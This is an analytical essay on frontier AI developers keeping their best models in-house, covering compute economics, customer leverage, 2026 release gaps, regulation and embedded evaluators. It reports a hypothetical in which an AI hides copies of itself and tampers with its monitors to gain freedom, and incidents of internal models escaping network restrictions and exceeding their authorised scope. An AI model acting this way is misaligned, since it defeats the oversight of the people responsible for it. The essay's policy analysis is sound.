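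Anthropic's spending on research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year, while its spending on serving paying customers slightly more than doubled. In the first half of 2026, each dollar of compute that Anthropic used for paying customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue, or $5.50 after partner fees and marketing. If Anthropic could have sold the extra output on the same terms, it gave up about $5.50 for each dollar of compute it kept for research, because it pays for its chips either way.

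Anthropic probably couldn't have done that with all $5.93 billion, because it would have had to sell three and a half times as many answers without cutting its prices. Subscribers on a fixed monthly fee also pay nothing extra for a bigger quota. But Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, so it did lose some sales, and it presumably expected the research to be worth more than those sales.

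A large research budget doesn't mean that a developer is keeping its best models for itself. According to Epoch AI's figures, research took about 95% of Z.ai's compute spending in the first half of 2025, yet Z.ai lets anyone download its GLM models. Research's share was high because Z.ai had few paying customers to serve.

### Why the best models might stay inside

*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders can use it too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that developers will be the first to use the most advanced AI systems and may never sell some of them.

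One reason a developer might keep its best model for itself is that AI researchers are its scarcest and most valuable workers. Stix and colleagues imagine a company using AI to go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, which could be worth far more than selling access to the AI. The other reason is that selling the model helps competitors, who can use it in their own research or distil it. Keeping the model secret also stops them from knowing how far behind they are.

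In one of Stix and colleagues' examples, a developer's internal AI lets it make a year of ordinary progress in algorithms every six months. Outsiders might not notice. A developer that improves its AI through software alone doesn't need new data centres, which have been one of the main signs of progress, and no customer or independent researcher can test a model that they can't use. Stix and colleagues describe two ways in which power could then build up unseen:

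- An AI system could gain it. A system that researchers have told to improve AI might learn that it gets further with more computing power and less human review. It could then hide copies of itself or tamper with the software that monitors it, while its useful work persuaded the researchers to give it more freedom.
- A few people could gain it. An executive and some trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the best model could use it to outcompete other companies in almost any industry, move faster than regulators could respond, and in the worst case help to overthrow a government.

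These scenarios are hypothetical, and the economic argument behind them has some weaknesses. Stix and colleagues expect the winner to take all partly because a model costs a lot to train and very little to run, but inference scaling makes models more expensive to run. Secrecy would also be harder if research needed many more chips for experiments, because the developer's suppliers would know that it had more chips, though not what its models could do.

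Ord has a similar worry about inference used during training. A developer that repeatedly amplifies and distils a model could make it much more intelligent without anyone outside the company knowing. Policymakers couldn't tell whether progress was accelerating, so they wouldn't know whether they needed emergency measures. The public couldn't try the model either, so they would be less prepared for its release. Ord therefore thinks it would be very valuable to make developers disclose what their systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near future.

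AI researchers seem to take seriously the possibility that developers will keep their best models for themselves. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 people gave a clear answer about what developers would do with models capable of AI research. Half of this small group expected developers to keep the models internal, a fifth expected a public release, and some of the others thought it would vary between companies. One participant expected developers to train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it.

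### What deployers would lose

A deployer's main leverage over a developer is the threat to take its money elsewhere. The threat is weakest when the developer's chips are worth nearly as much in research as they earn from sales. If the chips serving a deployer earn the developer $100 million a year and would be worth $90 million a year to its researchers, the developer loses only $10 million a year if the deployer leaves.

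Some deployers still have a lot of leverage over Anthropic. According to The Korea Times, two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, roughly $1.1 billion, and many of its largest customers had no long-term contract. But these deployers would lose much of their leverage if Anthropic's researchers could make equally good use of the chips that serve these customers.

Deployers also need to know what the best models can do. A hospital might sign a three-year contract for software to write up patients' notes without knowing that its supplier already has a model that could run the whole records department. The supplier would know that the software was about to become much less valuable, and the hospital would pay too much.

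Developers also sell products that compete with their own customers' products, so they may have a reason to give those customers worse service. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) discusses a pattern called "open early / closed late", in which a developer gives generous access at first and restricts it once customers find it hard to leave. Without raising prices, the developer can answer other companies' requests more slowly, reject more of them, or reserve the newest version of its model and the best features for its own products. It may prefer to weaken its competitors rather than drive them out, because they add variety to the products built on its model.

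Besanson and Celani suggest a way to detect this. An auditor would send similar requests through the developer's own product and a competing one, in the same region and at the same service level. If the developer's slowest answers took 2 seconds and the competitor's took 2.4, the gap would be 20%. A gap of more than 15% that lasted a week would call for an explanation, though there might be an innocent one, such as a shorter route through the network. The test compares only products the auditor can use, so it wouldn't reveal a model available only to the developer's own researchers.

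### Why developers would still sell

Developers need revenue from their models to pay their bills. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from customers who pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. If Anthropic withdrew its best models and customers left, it would still owe its suppliers, and its cash wouldn't cover the contracts for long.

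Investors will want revenue too, but they may not be able to force Anthropic to release a model. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company run by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with its stated public purpose. These rules give its leaders unusual freedom to hold back a profitable model, whether their reasons are good or bad. Investors can still refuse to provide more money when Anthropic next needs it.

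Customers also show a developer where its models fail. Stix and colleagues note that models for public release tend to get feedback from a more diverse group of users than internal models do. But a developer that mainly wants models that are better at AI research can learn a lot from its own staff. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), an opinion essay, says developers could record what their researchers do and train models to imitate it. The essay argues that there is not yet much point in automating any other job, except to earn or raise money. It predicts a period of a year or two when public models will be much worse at work unrelated to AI research than they could be.

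A developer that keeps its best models secret could also lose political support, which it needs to build data centres. Anthropic warns investors that a serious accident at any AI developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The backlash would probably be worse if the public hadn't known that the model involved existed. Stix and colleagues suggest that developers could tell governments about their internal models in exchange for energy and better security.

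These pressures give a developer good reasons to sell a competitive model, but not necessarily its best one. Suppose the strongest model on the market scores 166 on Epoch AI's index, and a developer has an internal model that scores 175. It can keep its customers by selling a model that scores 167. Its researchers then have an 8-point advantage over everybody else, or about seven months of progress at the recent rate.

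Keeping the best models in-house only works if no rival sells something better, and developers were competing fiercely in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of one another. Anthropic cut the price of its best public model by a fifth, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Developers wouldn't compete for customers like this if they had decided to do without them.

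### What developers held back in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI were nevertheless holding back models far more powerful than their public ones, according to people interviewed for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who also said that staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models internal.

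Outsiders can't check how large the difference is, but they have seen some of what the models can do. A mathematician at Anthropic used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library said they had formally verified the proof.

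The table compares some known delays between internal and outside use. Stix and colleagues describe the two older cases. For the 2026 models, the starting date is when the first public evidence of the model appeared, so the developers had probably started using them earlier.

| Model | In use or testing by | Available to outsiders | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | March 2023 | 6 months |
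| Voice Engine, OpenAI's voice imitation model | Late 2022 | Early 2024 | Over a year |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | April 2026, with restricted access | Probably weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early August 2026 | 3 September 2026, with limits on cyber functions | At least 4 weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September 2026 | Its successor came out on 17 November 2026 | 7 weeks until the successor |
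| OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model | Early October 2026 | Still unreleased in late November 2026 | At least 7 weeks |

In June, Anthropic published safety documentation for Claude Fable 5, a public model. If Fable 5 was roughly as capable as Mythos Preview, the public got that level of capability about two months after selected users did.

A developer could hold back a model because the developer can't control it, worries that outsiders might misuse it, has too few chips to serve it, or wants an advantage over rivals. These reasons should lead to different behaviour.

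A developer worried about misuse can sell the model with its dangerous functions blocked. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 only to verified organisations and some of its business customers. TecAdmin reports that the two are the same underlying model at the same price, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. A chip shortage wouldn't explain the restriction, because Anthropic was willing to run the same model for anyone. Rivals could also buy most of the model's abilities. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, and Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber functions.

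A model its developer can't control is risky to use internally too. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported in September that it had shelved the model, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model got around its network restrictions, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). A company seeking only an advantage over its rivals would hardly have paused its own research for 11 days. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security.

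A developer short of chips would be more likely to ration a model or charge a high price for it, and would release it more widely as new chips arrived. Anthropic has rationed its products in this way, but none of the cases above clearly fits a shortage.

Competitive motives for withholding a model are the hardest to detect, because a developer has no reason to admit to them and gains the same advantage when it withholds a model over a real safety problem. It would be most suspicious if a developer called a model too dangerous to sell but ran it on a large share of its own chips with few restrictions. Some of Mills's interviewees feared the opposite, that executives would put profits first and release unsafe models.

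### Who can check internal use

Laws could replace some of the information that customers get by using a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, January 2026) compares how European and American rules treat internal use. The only state laws it covers are those of California and New York, so it leaves out Illinois.

The EU AI Act seems to apply when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use. It exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper consider this exception narrow. Ord is less hopeful, because he reads the threshold for the strictest rules as requiring oversight only when a developer places the model on the EU market. Even on Kwon and Casper's reading, developers owe detailed reports on a model only once they place it on the market, so for purely internal systems, regulators mostly have to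 rely on a general description of the company's safety procedures.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly cover internal use:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of internal use | Every quarter | Every quarter |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Developers must register | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for some employees | No |
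| Independent verification | No | No |

New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Both laws use the word "extensively" to help decide which internal use counts, but neither defines it. Regulators get confidential summaries of the risks, without the test results behind them. The three months between summaries could also be too long. If AI made software research eight times as fast, a developer would make two years of ordinary software progress in that time.

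A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, data and model weights. But they could enforce it only when a developer released a system, so it would do little about a model that never left the company.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers describe what each internal model can do, how they use it, what safeguards it has and who oversees it. They could include some of this in public documents and some in private reports to regulators.

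In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed embedding independent evaluators inside AI developers to watch the work as it happens, followed by coordination within the industry and between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic on its own committed to embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

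Embedded evaluators would resemble the American nuclear inspectors Kwon and Casper mention, who work at the plants and can see monitoring data in real time. They could tell regulators about a powerful internal model long before regulators would read about it in a quarterly summary, if the developer let them see the model and report what they found. They might still struggle to keep up with new models. Anthropic warns that these could arrive too quickly for the company itself to evaluate and safeguard, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

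Evaluators and regulators can replace some of the knowledge that customers would lose, but unlike customers, they can't threaten to switch to another developer. None of the laws that Kwon and Casper compare appears to require developers to sell a hospital the model that their own staff use. Besanson and Celani's proposals would come closer by requiring a dominant AI provider to offer similar buyers fair terms and serve them as well as it serves its own products. But those duties concern products that compete with customers' products, so a developer could probably avoid them by using its best model only for research.
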